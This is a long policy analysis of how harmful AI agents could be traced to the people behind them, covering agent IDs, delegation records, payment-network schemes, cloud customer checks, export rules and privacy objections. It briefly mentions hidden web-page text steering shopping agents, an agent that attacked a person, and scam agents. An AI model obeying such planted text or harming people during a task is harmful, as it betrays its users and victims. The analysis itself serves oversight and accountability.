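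### Giving each agent an ID

A phone signature authenticates a number, and a web signature authenticates a domain. Thousands of agents may share a single number or domain, so researchers have proposed IDs for individual agents.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. They compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which distinguishes one Boeing 747 from another and can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history. An ID would contain a unique identifier and a set of attributes, such as the company running the system, its safety test results and any earlier incidents. Including the user's identity might be appropriate only where the stakes are high, and the ID could hide it from everyone except the authorities.

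A separate ID for each session is useful because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently. One user may give harmful instructions, or an attacker may hijack one session and leave the rest alone. Existing identifiers can't always separate these cases. A user account groups together all the agents that the user runs. An access key usually works with only one online service, so it can't connect an agent's activities across several.

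An ID also has to withstand three kinds of attack. Somebody could alter it in transit, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Secure connections prevent alteration, and signatures prevent forgery. To stop the third attack, the issuer has to tie the ID to what the agent sends. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from standards that attach signed records of origin to images and other content. Even then, the recipient has to trust that the issuer put accurate information in the ID.

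*Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, gives an example of how an investigation might use such an ID. A regulator receives reports of a financial scam and finds an agent's identifier in the transactions. The regulator looks up the agent's record and asks the company running it to investigate or shut it down. This would not quite work for the granddaughter call because the man makes the payment himself, so the identifier would have to be attached to the call.

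### Binding the agent to a legal person

An agent's ID may not identify anyone legally responsible for it. Identity binding would fill this gap by linking the agent to a legally responsible person or organisation, as a number plate links a car to its owner. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when the law requires, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. One agent might be bound to several parties, such as the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work and their employer.

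Binding would also make it harder for one person to pose as many. Chan and colleagues mention a man who made millions of dollars from Spotify by creating music with software and playing it from fake accounts. If each account had been traceable to a verified person, he would have needed many real identities. An operator who wanted to run a thousand scam agents under a thousand names would face the same obstacle.

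They also propose certification, in which an auditor or another party makes a signed claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely a human supervises it. TRUSTe, later TrustArc, sold privacy certificates to websites but often failed to check the sites it certified. Research from 2009 found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. Dishonest sites had more to gain from looking respectable. Certificates for agents could also attract dishonest customers unless somebody checks the certifiers.

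In a 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments with IDs rather than compulsory IDs everywhere. The experiments would take place where agents can have large effects, such as making payments or contacting people. A payment service could, for instance, let agents without IDs make only a few transactions an hour. As a precedent for voluntary adoption, they cited secure web connections, which became normal after browser makers and others promoted them, although no central authority enforced their use.

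The 2025 paper is more cautious about requiring IDs. Many services deal with ordinary software as well as agents, and demanding an ID from every program may be impractical. A service that requires IDs only from agents needs a way to recognise agents that do not declare themselves. Thieves could also steal IDs, and leaked activity records could lead attackers to valuable targets. Any scheme that collects names also raises privacy objections.

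### Recording who delegated to whom

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, and the signature on the last request may not identify the first agent. Web Bot Auth defers this problem, but it allows several signatures on one request, so an agent and the remote browser it uses can both sign. The browser's signature shows that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but doesn't prove that the agent authorised the browser to act on its behalf.

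*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would record this authority. Each agent receives an identity card signed by a central registry. The card links the agent to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs, and lists everything the agent may do. A separate piece of software, called the kernel, keeps the agent's private key and signs for it, so an attacker who takes control of the agent can't simply copy the key.

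When an agent wants help, it asks the kernel to create a card for a new agent. The kernel checks the first agent's card and the permissions it wants to pass on. If S stands for a set of permissions, the rule is:

S(child) ⊆ S(parent)

The child can receive some or all of its parent's permissions but no others. A parent that can search the web and send email can give its child permission to search the web, but not to make payments. The same rule applies whenever a child creates another agent, so permissions can't grow along the chain. The child's card can't outlast its parent's, and cancelling the parent's card cancels the cards of all its descendants.

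The agents' records also preserve the chain, because each record of model use lists the cards from the first agent to the one that did the work, so the work can be traced to the first agent's operator. Agents also sign a log of their actions. Each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry, so an entry that is later changed no longer matches the hash in the next one. Records like these would supply the link missing from the log in *Auditable Agents*.

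However, the design depends on an honest registry and a secure kernel. Zou and colleagues offer three levels of protection for the private key, and the weakest is a restricted file on an ordinary computer. An operator who controls that computer could probably read the key and rewrite the log. Operators identify themselves by signing in through a service such as Google or GitHub, which may establish only that somebody controls an account. Zou and colleagues present the system as a concept and leave performance tests and reports of real use to later papers.

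### Government work on agent identity

The US government is still working out what a standard for agent identity should contain. Its main project began with NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper made up largely of questions. NIST asked what information an agent's identity needs, whether that identity should last longer than a single task, and how to issue, update and cancel an agent's keys. It released the paper on 5 February 2026 and accepted comments until 2 April.

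NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a description of a conference session. It has since released a summary of the comments, and now invites feedback on a rolling basis on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It also plans a project to demonstrate how the technology could work.

Two posts on NIST's blog continued the discussion. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and in October, Booth (2026) discussed design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The concept paper's questions are mainly about how organisations can identify and control agents on their own systems. Identifying agents this way would help a company find out which of its agents had caused harm, but an outsider harmed by the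 agent might still not know which company to ask.

The US government has the same problem with its own AI agents. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies did not yet share a single system for establishing an agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

### What each signature proves

These schemes all use signatures, but a valid signature leads to something different in each:

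| Scheme | What a valid signature establishes | What an investigator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| STIR/SHAKEN, level A | A named carrier vouches for its customer's right to use a **number** | The customer's name, and whether it was acting for somebody else |
| STIR/SHAKEN, level C | A named carrier passed on the call | Who placed the call, and whether they had the right to the number |
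| Web Bot Auth, with a directory on the signer's website | The signer used a key that a particular **domain** publishes | Who controls the domain, and who set the agent's task |
| Web Bot Auth, when a site knows the key but can't link it to a directory | The signer holds a particular **key** | Who holds the key |
| InterSAGE | A registry linked the agent to an **operator** account | The legal person behind the account |
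| Identity binding | Somebody checked the identity of a **person** or company and linked it to the agent | Whether that party directed the harmful action |

The schemes already in use trace activity only as far as a carrier, a domain or a key, and those that would trace it to an operator or a person are still proposals. One reason is that a phone company or website owner can prove control of a number or domain by technical means, while establishing a legal identity requires documents and someone to check them.

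The weaker marks can still save an investigator time. A carrier has billing records for the customer behind a number, and a domain's registrar may have the owner's payment details. In the granddaughter call, a signature could lead the police directly to the carrier, but they would still need the voice platform to identify its customer.

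## The case for customer checks at payment networks and cloud hosts

Supporters of customer checks would begin an investigation with the companies that took money or moved it. In the granddaughter call, the voice platform billed somebody for the calls, a cloud host billed somebody for the server, and a bank opened the account that received the $3,000. Each dealt with a customer before the scam began and can stop serving that customer once it learns what happened.

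An operator can replace a signing key or a domain in minutes, but a bank account or the right to accept card payments takes longer to replace, and losing either can be expensive. Supporters therefore expect customer checks to deter some operators as well as identify them.

Payment records can also fill gaps in other companies' records. A small voice platform may have only a customer's email address and card number. But the opening digits of the card number identify the bank that issued it, and that bank has normally checked the cardholder's identity. An investigator with the legal power to do so can then ask the bank who the cardholder is. This method fails if the card is stolen, and it may fail if the customer pays in cryptocurrency.

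### How an agent pays with a card

An ordinary card purchase involves at least five parties: the cardholder, the issuing bank that provided the card, a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, the merchant, and the acquiring bank that handles the merchant's payments. The merchant sends the card details and the price to its acquiring bank. The acquiring bank asks the issuing bank for approval through the network, and the money moves later.

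An AI agent complicates this in two ways. The merchant can't easily distinguish a customer's shopping agent from a hostile bot, and a consumer who gives an agent a full card number has little control over what it buys. Visa's answer combines several measures, which its risk officer Lobo (2025), in *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce*, describes. A purchase would go roughly like this:

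1. Visa vets the company that provides the agent, a process it calls Know Your Agent.
2. The consumer allows the agent to use a card and sets limits, such as a maximum price. A fingerprint or face scan can confirm that the consumer is the one giving permission.
3. The agent receives an agent-bound token, a substitute for the card number that only this agent can use.
4. The agent visits the shop and signs its requests, using the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth.
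5. When the agent pays, Visa compares the purchase with the consumer's limits. A separate identifier marks the transaction as an agent's, so the issuing bank can apply suitable fraud rules.

The Trusted Agent Protocol covers the fourth step. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, a merchant that checks the signature can confirm that a Visa-approved agent sent the request and that nobody altered it.

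The request can also contain information about the purchase. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* lists three kinds: a signal that the agent wants to look up or buy a specific product, data that helps the merchant recognise an existing customer, and, optionally, payment details. Visa developed the protocol with Cloudflare, and the first version applies only to Visa's network.

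A charge on an agent-bound token identifies the one cardholder who let that agent use the card, while a web signature may identify only the agent's provider.

Mastercard's Agent Pay works similarly. Mastercard registers agents and gives them tokens that stand in for a consumer's card, so a charge made with a token can be traced to both the agent and the cardholder. The token alone doesn't prove what the consumer asked the agent to buy.

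Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record that confirms which cardholder authorised the agent and captures the specific instructions and the agent's dealings with the merchant. If the consumer is present and approves the cart, the record includes that approval. If the agent is shopping alone, the merchant can consult the record and decide whether to ask for confirmation before completing the sale.

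Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, said the company would build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay in the months after the announcement. Mastercard also published the specification and sample software for others, including rival payment networks, to use.

The schemes make the following links:

| What has to be linked | Visa's protocol and tokens | Mastercard Agent Pay | Verifiable Intent |
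|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | The token stands in for a card that a bank issued to the consumer | The token stands in for the consumer's card | The record confirms which cardholder authorised the agent |
| Agent | The agent signs its requests and has its own token | The token belongs to a registered agent | The record covers the agent's dealings with the merchant |
| Instruction | Spending limits, and a signal that the agent intends to buy | Whatever the agent submits about the consumer's intent | The consumer's specific instructions, with proof of authorisation |
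| Charge | The payment uses the token and has an identifier for agent purchases | The payment uses the token | The record includes the resulting purchase |

Verifiable Intent also uses selective disclosure, which gives each party only the details it needs from the record. No single participant sees the full record, according to Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments*. This helps keep companies from learning everything shoppers ask their agents for, but it also means an investigator may need several companies to cooperate to reconstruct a single purchase.

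### A disputed purchase

Suppose a cyclist tells her shopping agent to buy a medium bicycle helmet for no more than $100. The agent pays $95 to a shop she has never heard of, and a children's helmet arrives. The shop refuses to take it back, so she asks her bank to reverse the charge, which card companies call a chargeback. If all the records described above exist, the dispute might run as follows:

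1. Her bank looks up the charge. The identifier shows that an agent made the purchase, and the token shows which agent it was and whose card it used.
2. The bank sends the dispute through the card network to the shop's acquiring bank, which asks the shop for evidence.
3. The shop supplies the order, proof of delivery and the agent's signed request.
4. The bank obtains the relevant part of the Verifiable Intent record, which contains her instruction and the limit of $100.

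The file now identifies the cyclist, her agent, the shop and the payment. It also proves that she gave the agent permission to buy a helmet. The order was for a medium, at a price below her limit, so according to the file, the agent did what she asked.

The file doesn't include the reason for the mistake. The shop may not have said that the helmet was for children, the agent may have overlooked a clear label, or somebody may have hidden text in the page that steered shopping agents towards unsold stock. To decide between these explanations, the bank would need a copy of the page as the agent received it and a log of what the agent did before checkout. The file probably doesn't identify the model session either, so the vendor could not easily find its own record of the purchase.

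Chargebacks911, a company that handles payment disputes, argues that this problem will be common. According to The Paypers, the company says the existing dispute process is based on the assumption that a human decided to buy something, whereas an agent may act on permission the consumer gave much earlier. It recommends that merchants and banks record the scope of that permission when the consumer grants it, and log what the agent does while shopping. Chargebacks911 sells software for keeping such records, so it stands to gain from the recommendation, but the helmet case suggests that the gap in the dispute process is real.

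The company's technology chief, Donald Kossmann, adds that agents weaken the evidence banks already use. Fraud systems look for human habits, such as a familiar device or a typical pattern of purchases. Agents behave so consistently that these signals are less useful for defending legitimate sales and spotting fraudulent ones.

American Express has taken a simpler approach to liability by promising to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network. The cyclist would get her money back without proving who was at fault, but the promise could also reduce the pressure to find out. If hidden text on the shop's page caused the mistake, somebody would still need to investigate the page before other agents read it.

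Payment records would quickly identify the cyclist as the operator, because her bank knows who she is. But she had no reason to hide. These schemes cover agents from vetted providers, whose customers want their purchases to go through. They would catch a careless operator far more reliably than a malicious one, who might never enrol.

### The banks behind spam

The best evidence that payments can constrain malicious operators comes from email spam. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) followed spam from the message to the delivery of the goods to find which services spammers relied on would be hardest to replace.

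Researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, and concentrated on sites selling medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. They visited the sites, grouped them by the sales programme that ran them, and placed more than 100 orders. Transaction details for 76 of those orders identified only 13 acquiring banks. Three of the banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. They were in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011).

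The 95% is partly an extrapolation, because Levchenko and colleagues did not buy from every site. They assumed that all the sites in a sales programme used the same bank, and their purchases supported this with two exceptions.

Other services were concentrated too, but spammers could replace them cheaply. One registrar, a company that sells web addresses, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a new domain cost as little as a dollar. Some hosts that tolerated abuse charged $30 a month. Replacing a bank was harder, because the seller had to satisfy a new bank, a card network and usually a payment processor. Even among middlemen who advertised to risky businesses, Levchenko and colleagues found none that would open an account in less than five days.

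The researchers kept buying for four months after the main study. Many sellers still used the same bank, and most of those that moved went to another bank already on the list. Only one new bank appeared. This supports the idea that few banks were willing to take such customers, although four months is a short test and nobody was yet trying to close all the accounts.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that US issuing banks refuse certain payments to the foreign banks. They did not expect the foreign banks themselves to cooperate, since selling the goods might be legal where those banks operated. Investigators could add a bank to the blocked list after a few test purchases, while a spammer would need days or weeks to find a replacement bank. US card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way.

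Stefan Savage, who co-wrote the study, argued in Scientific American's *Secret to Stopping Spam* that defenders who spend money closing "some technical hole that has very little business impact on the bad guys" will leave the spammers' business running. By the same reasoning, a bank account would be a better place than a web address to stop a harmful agent.

### After the merchant accounts closed

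Card networks and brand owners soon tried something close to this. From June 2011, Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk merchants, demanded more checks from the banks that served them, and raised its fines. Brand owners bought counterfeit goods from suspect sites and reported the sites. The card network used the purchase to identify the acquiring bank, then told the bank to deal with the merchant or face penalties.

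For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues placed orders with 40 sales programmes over two years and recorded which merchant account received each payment. They also obtained a list of the accounts that brand owners had complained about. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

The researchers then checked what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same programme. The table gives the outcomes for accounts that stopped receiving payments with and without a complaint:

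| Outcome of the next purchase | Software, no complaint (44 accounts) | Software, complaint (16) | Medicines, no complaint (141) | Medicines, complaint (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 41% | 13% | 35% | 9% |
| Payment went through a different bank | 41% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 38% | 18% | 13% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. For both kinds of goods together, 69% of the next purchases after a complaint went through a different bank, and 21% failed. That failure rate is only three percentage points above the 18% for accounts that closed without a complaint. The comparison is rough because banks may have closed some of the other accounts under pressure too, and the software figures cover only 16 complaints.

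Changing banks could still cost a merchant money. An acquiring bank must repay customers if a merchant disappears, so banks often held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A merchant that lost its account could also lose this money, which in many cases came to more than $1 million.

The software trade suffered much more than the table alone suggests. In November 2011, one programme told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that the programme was closing while it looked for another bank. A forum user soon reported that all the programmes selling such software had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to a campaign that targeted every programme and pursued each new account, which left even banks and processors specialising in risky merchants with little reason to accept these programmes.

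Medicine sellers had more money and faced a less complete campaign, and many adapted. Some kept accounts at several banks. Others tried to block investigators' test purchases, which reveal the merchant's bank only if the order is accepted. They telephoned new customers, asked for scans of driving licences, or rejected cards from banks that investigators had used before. One programme began requiring a prescription.

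These defences also drove away real customers. After one programme began checking customers' identities to protect itself from investigators, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

### How far this carries over to agents

The evidence applies most directly to agents that sell things. An operator who uses agents to advertise fake medicine or trap people in subscriptions needs to accept payments from many strangers, as spammers did. An investigator can buy something, find the acquiring bank and ask the card network to act, whether a person or an agent wrote the advertisement.

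Checks on merchants would miss the many harmful agents that sell nothing. The MJ Rathbun agent attacked Shambaugh without asking anyone for money, and an agent that breaks into a server to steal data doesn't need a merchant account. Merchant checks had the same limitation against spam. Virus Bulletin pointed out in 2011 that a significant part of spam did not sell goods directly, and warned that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

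The granddaughter call falls somewhere in between. The operator needs money from strangers but asks for a bank transfer, so no card network can fine the receiving bank. Investigators could still adapt the test purchase by having a decoy play the frightened grandfather and collect the account number without sending money. The receiving bank could then freeze the account before real victims paid into it. Whether this would work as well depends on how easily the operator can find new accounts. A personal account, perhaps one that its owner lends for a fee, may be much easier to find than a merchant account.

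The spam studies also measured disruption rather than attribution. The researchers identified banks and merchant accounts, and complaints closed some of those accounts, but nobody had to learn who owned the business. McCoy and colleagues describe criminal middlemen who opened accounts for a series of shell companies and passed other sellers' payments through them. A bank could therefore check every document and still have the wrong name on file, even if closing the account would stop the harm.

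The findings are also weak evidence about operators as buyers. A spammer needed a bank that would accept a risky merchant, and few banks would. An operator who wants to rent a server or buy model access needs only an ordinary card, which thousands of banks issue. Nothing in the spam data suggests that three banks, or even thirty, issue most of the cards malicious operators use.

The companies that sell to those operators are a closer parallel. A voice platform or a reseller of model access is itself a merchant, and it probably depends on card payments. If it ignored repeated evidence that scammers were using its service, a card network could treat it as Visa treated online pharmacies and require its acquiring bank to check it more closely. The threat of losing card payments might persuade the platform to identify its customers, which would give investigators a better record than the card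 number alone. This approach needs no new law, but it would give two private companies considerable power over which AI services survive.

### Customer checks for rented computing

Supporters of know-your-customer (KYC) rules want cloud hosts to check their customers as banks do. A host would verify a customer's identity before renting out a server, keep the evidence, and refuse or report certain customers. Some proposals would cover anyone who rents a server, while others would cover only customers who rent enough computing power to train a very capable AI model. The narrower rule would spare most businesses but miss nearly all operators of ordinary agents.

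In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a broad rule that would have required US cloud hosts, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identities of foreign customers. Hosts would have collected customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses they connected from. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

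The draft relied on two presidential orders. The first, from January 2021, responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers for short periods and abandoned them before investigators arrived. The second, from October 2023, added the reports on AI training, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. No final rule appears to have followed the draft, so US hosts probably still have no general federal duty to verify who rents a server.

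Even in its original form, the proposal would have helped trace only some agents. It targeted foreign customers, though hosts would have had to ask every customer enough questions to find out who was foreign. An American operator with genuine documents would have passed that check and faced no further requirement under the rule. The police could still have asked the host for the operator's details, but would have depended on what the host had chosen to collect.

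Customer checks have advanced further in rules about advanced AI chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The revision replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker models to China and Macau.

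Among other conditions, the company receiving the chips must use rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised parties from using them remotely. Before the chips leave the United States, the applicant must also give BIS a list of remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

### The data-centre rule of November 2026

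A wider rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced American chip could often rent one in another country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this gap to an official opinion of January 2009 that US export rules did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that opinion in 2014. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on the chips.

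The rule requires a licence for some exports and transfers of covered chips, rather than simply banning the rental of computers to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting or transferring the chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

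"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading customers over several linked buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive.

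Data centres that already supplied this much computing power to these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so details may change.

To comply, a large host must find out who a customer's ultimate parent is and where that parent has its headquarters, rather than rely on the address on an invoice. Similar checks could help investigators when a shell company rents computing power for a campaign of harmful agents, because the host may already have traced the shell's ownership.

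But the rule governs access to computing power, and it gives victims no right to learn who rented a server. Its threshold also excludes almost every individual agent. The software behind the granddaughter call could run on a cheap server with no AI chip, since the model runs on the vendor's machines. An operator could place thousands of such calls without coming near the equivalent of 760 H100s. The rule shows that a government can make hosts investigate their customers, but it doesn't cover the customers who matter most for tracing ordinary agents.

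### What a host can observe

If the police already have the voice platform's records, they may find in them the network address of the server that connected to the platform. The address leads to a cloud host, which can look up the account that rented the server, how the customer paid and where the customer logged in from.

Some hosts keep records of the addresses a server contacted. In the granddaughter case, these might show repeated short connections to a model vendor and a voice platform at the time of the call. That pattern would support the theory that an agent was running but would not prove it, because ordinary customer-service software connects to the same companies. Many websites also share network addresses, so the host may not know which service a server was using.

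Because encryption hides the contents of the traffic, the host can't tell a scam script from a restaurant's booking assistant. If the operator rents AI chips and runs a freely available model on them, the host can see that the chips are in heavy use, but not whether the model is writing scam calls or summarising legal documents, and no vendor has a log of the conversation.

The records a cloud host holds also depend on what it sells. Some hosts offer access to models or run agents for customers as a managed service, so, like model vendors, they may have records of inputs, outputs and tool calls. A host that rents out only a bare server has none of these by default.

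Unlike the other companies, a host controls the physical machine, so it can often copy a customer's disk and sometimes the server's memory. Contracts and privacy law normally keep it from looking, but a court order may permit a copy. The disk could contain the agent's instructions, its list of phone numbers, and the access keys for its vendor and voice platform accounts. A vendor could use such a key to find the account directly, without searching anyone's conversations for a distinctive phrase.

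Customers can reduce what such a copy reveals by encrypting the disk or by using confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts the server's memory with keys the host doesn't have. Many legitimate businesses use these protections for medical or financial data, so using them is not evidence of wrongdoing.

With most small operators, how quickly the police contact the host matters more than either of these protections. Somebody who rents a server by the hour can delete it when the calls are finished, and the host may then reuse the storage. If the police ask the next day, the host may have only billing details and a traffic summary. If they ask while the server is still running, the host can preserve the disk and disconnect the agent before it makes another call.

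## The case against relying on intermediaries

In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring phone companies across the US to obtain any customer's name, physical address, government-issued ID number and an alternative phone number before connecting them or renewing their service. The companies would have to keep these details for at least four years after the customer left. According to PYMNTS, FCC chairman Brendan Carr has argued that some phone companies let bad actors in by failing to vet their customers.

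Civil liberties groups asked the FCC to abandon or narrow the plan. Their comments are about phone calls, but most of their arguments apply to any scheme that requires companies to identify customers so investigators can trace agents. Open-web advocates and small phone companies have raised similar objections to signed traffic.

### A verified agent can still do harm

Knowing who runs an agent doesn't reveal what the agent will do. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) makes this point about signed web requests. An agent with a valid signature can copy a shop's entire catalogue at a rate the shop never agreed to. A thief may have stolen the agent's key, or the company that runs the agent may change its business after six months of good behaviour. Prosopo compares the signature to the padlock in a browser, which shows only that the connection goes to the party named in the certificate. Many people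 took the padlock to mean that a site was honest, and phishing sites exploited this.

Prosopo sells software that detects bots by their behaviour, so it has an interest in showing that signatures are not enough. But it accepts that a verified identity is better than an unverifiable one, and recommends that sites check both identity and behaviour.

The objection is weaker when signatures are used to trace agents than when websites use them to decide which agents to admit. A website has to predict whether an agent will misbehave, and a name is poor evidence of that, whereas an investigator already knows the agent misbehaved and needs the name. Signatures help the investigator only if harmful agents sign their requests, and Prosopo expects that ticket scalpers' tools and many scrapers never will.

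### Honest customers register and offenders move

*Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that ordinary subscribers have neither the means nor the desire to place millions of calls, and that the callers who do may be overseas or able to evade the checks. The two groups cite a 2023 FTC statement that a significant proportion of illegal robocalls, perhaps most, came from abroad.

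That evidence is dated, since few of the Industry Traceback Group's recent traces ended abroad. But the newer figures may support the objection if foreign callers now hide behind American shell companies, which already have the paperwork that a customer check would require.

Two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), use the car-warranty robocall campaign of 2021 as their example in *Advancing Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026). The operators they describe used shell companies, aliases, short-lived phone companies and stolen identities. These operators' credentials looked valid and would probably have passed the proposed checks.

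The best reply comes from other consumer advocates. The National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments* (2026), which Consumer Reports and three other groups joined, accepts that some callers will lie. But building a false identity costs money and exposes the caller to further criminal penalties, and the caller loses service if the phone company discovers the lie. The center also wants phone companies to ask how much traffic a customer expects to send. If a dentist's office then started dialling thousands of strangers an hour, its phone company would have a reason to investigate, whatever name was on the account. This also partly answers the objection about intent.

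CDT and EPIC reply that the FCC has no evidence that its checks would deter scammers or help find them. The effect probably depends on the operator. A fraud ring with a supply of stolen documents could absorb the cost of passing the checks, while someone who wants one cheap account for a scam agent might give up or run the agent on services without such checks.

### Losing the anonymous phone line

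Some people need a phone that nobody can link to them. The EFF and ACLU describe a woman who needs another line to call a shelter because her abuser controls her phone. Whistleblowers and their press contacts need such phones for similar reasons.

Other people would simply fail the check:

- About 2.6 million adult US citizens have no government photo ID at all, according to a survey that EFF and ACLU cite. CDT and EPIC cite another analysis, in which more than 7 million had none that was still valid.
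- Homeless people may have no physical address. The FCC also asked whether to reject P.O. boxes and mail-forwarding addresses because criminals use them, but survivors of domestic violence use them too.
- Someone buying their only phone has no alternative number to give.

The National Consumer Law Center shares many of these concerns. It would exempt prepaid mobile plans that shops sell to individuals, but require checks for bulk prepaid sales, monthly mobile contracts and all internet calling that connects to ordinary phone numbers. It argues that internet callers would lose little, because they must already have broadband and can use apps such as Signal or WhatsApp when they need anonymity.

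This is only partly convincing, because a survivor can't use Signal to call a court or an employer's landline, and these apps have generally required a phone number at registration. A prepaid phone would solve both problems, so the center's plan depends heavily on its exemption for prepaid phones.

CDT and EPIC would prefer no expansion. If the FCC goes ahead, they want checks only for likely sources of robocalls, such as high-volume callers, customers who buy numbers in bulk, and customers based abroad. The two camps disagree mainly about individuals with internet calling accounts or monthly contracts. This matters for AI agents because a scammer could open an ordinary internet calling account and have an agent place a few well-researched calls a day. The center's plan would require a check on that customer, but the narrower plan might not.

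### Stores of sensitive data

Phone companies have a poor record of protecting the data they already hold. A breach at T-Mobile in 2021 exposed the Social Security and driver's licence numbers of about 77 million people, according to CDT and EPIC. In 2024 intruders took the call and text records of nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers from a cloud platform that required only a username and password. The FCC has also fined four large carriers nearly $200 million for selling customers' locations without consent. The proposed rule would also cover more than 4,000 small wired carriers and nearly 500 small wireless ones, many of which may have weaker security.

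Tracing an agent could require a model vendor's logs, which contain users' conversations and so reveal more than an ID number. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over people's activities, information about the agents becomes information about their users. An agent may also be easier to watch than a person, because a single company often runs it and can see everything it does. The paper also warns that a few cloud hosts dominate their market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

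CDT and EPIC propose that when companies must collect data, they encrypt it where possible, use it only against fraud, never sell it, and keep it for the shortest period demonstrably necessary. The limit on retention conflicts with tracing, which needs logs that last until the victim reports the harm.

### Anonymous visits to websites

A website that can identify each bot can also exclude the ones it finds inconvenient. *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, an internet draft (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), gives three examples. A government site might block bots that track law enforcement, a housing or employment site might block bots that look for discrimination, and a shop might block bots that compare prices. Each site would use accurate signatures to avoid scrutiny, so better verification would make the problem worse.

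Supporters of Web Bot Auth can reply that it identifies platforms, whose operators often want to be recognized, and need not identify their users. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) calls extending it to individual users of AI platforms "an unacceptable privacy risk". Identifying only the platform protects its users, but an investigator would learn only which platform was involved. It also doesn't protect a small watchdog group that runs its own bot and signs with its own domain.

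### Who decides which agents get in

A signature is useful only if a site accepts it, and many sites leave that decision to a security company. Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, estimate that about 20% of websites use Cloudflare, and that it has over 82% of the market for software against bots and denial-of-service attacks. They object to Cloudflare's decision to block AI crawlers by default unless the crawlers' owners pay. Cloudflare also maintains the list of blocked bots, and they worry that it could add a partner's competitor to it. Balázs Nemethi, a contributor to an online community for agent developers, supports signatures but objects to Cloudflare as "the arbiter and on-ramp" (*Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, 2025).

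According to Chan and colleagues, if useful services accepted agents only from certified companies, people might have to use those companies, even ones that logged too much or served speakers of less common languages badly.

Cloudflare has responded with an open format for lists of agents and their keys. Anyone can write such a list and any site can import it, so a site could rely on a list from a university or trade association instead of Cloudflare's. This removes a technical barrier, but Cloudflare would still choose the default list for its own customers, and many site owners never change a default setting.

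A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops for its users, raises the same problem of control. A commentary in Harvard's JOLT Digest argues, as Amazon does, that agents must identify themselves. It proposes that the user's delegation determine whom an agent acts for, and that the platform's permission determine where it may act. A platform could then not deny that an agent has a legitimate principal, but it could still refuse the agent access.

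### The burden on small providers

Checks with a fixed cost are a greater burden on a company with 5,000 customers than on one with 50 million. *FCC Robocall Proceeding* (Duarte, 2026) presents the Consumer Access & Choice Coalition's objections to earlier FCC proposals to attach more information about callers to their calls. The coalition's members sell internet calling mainly to individuals.

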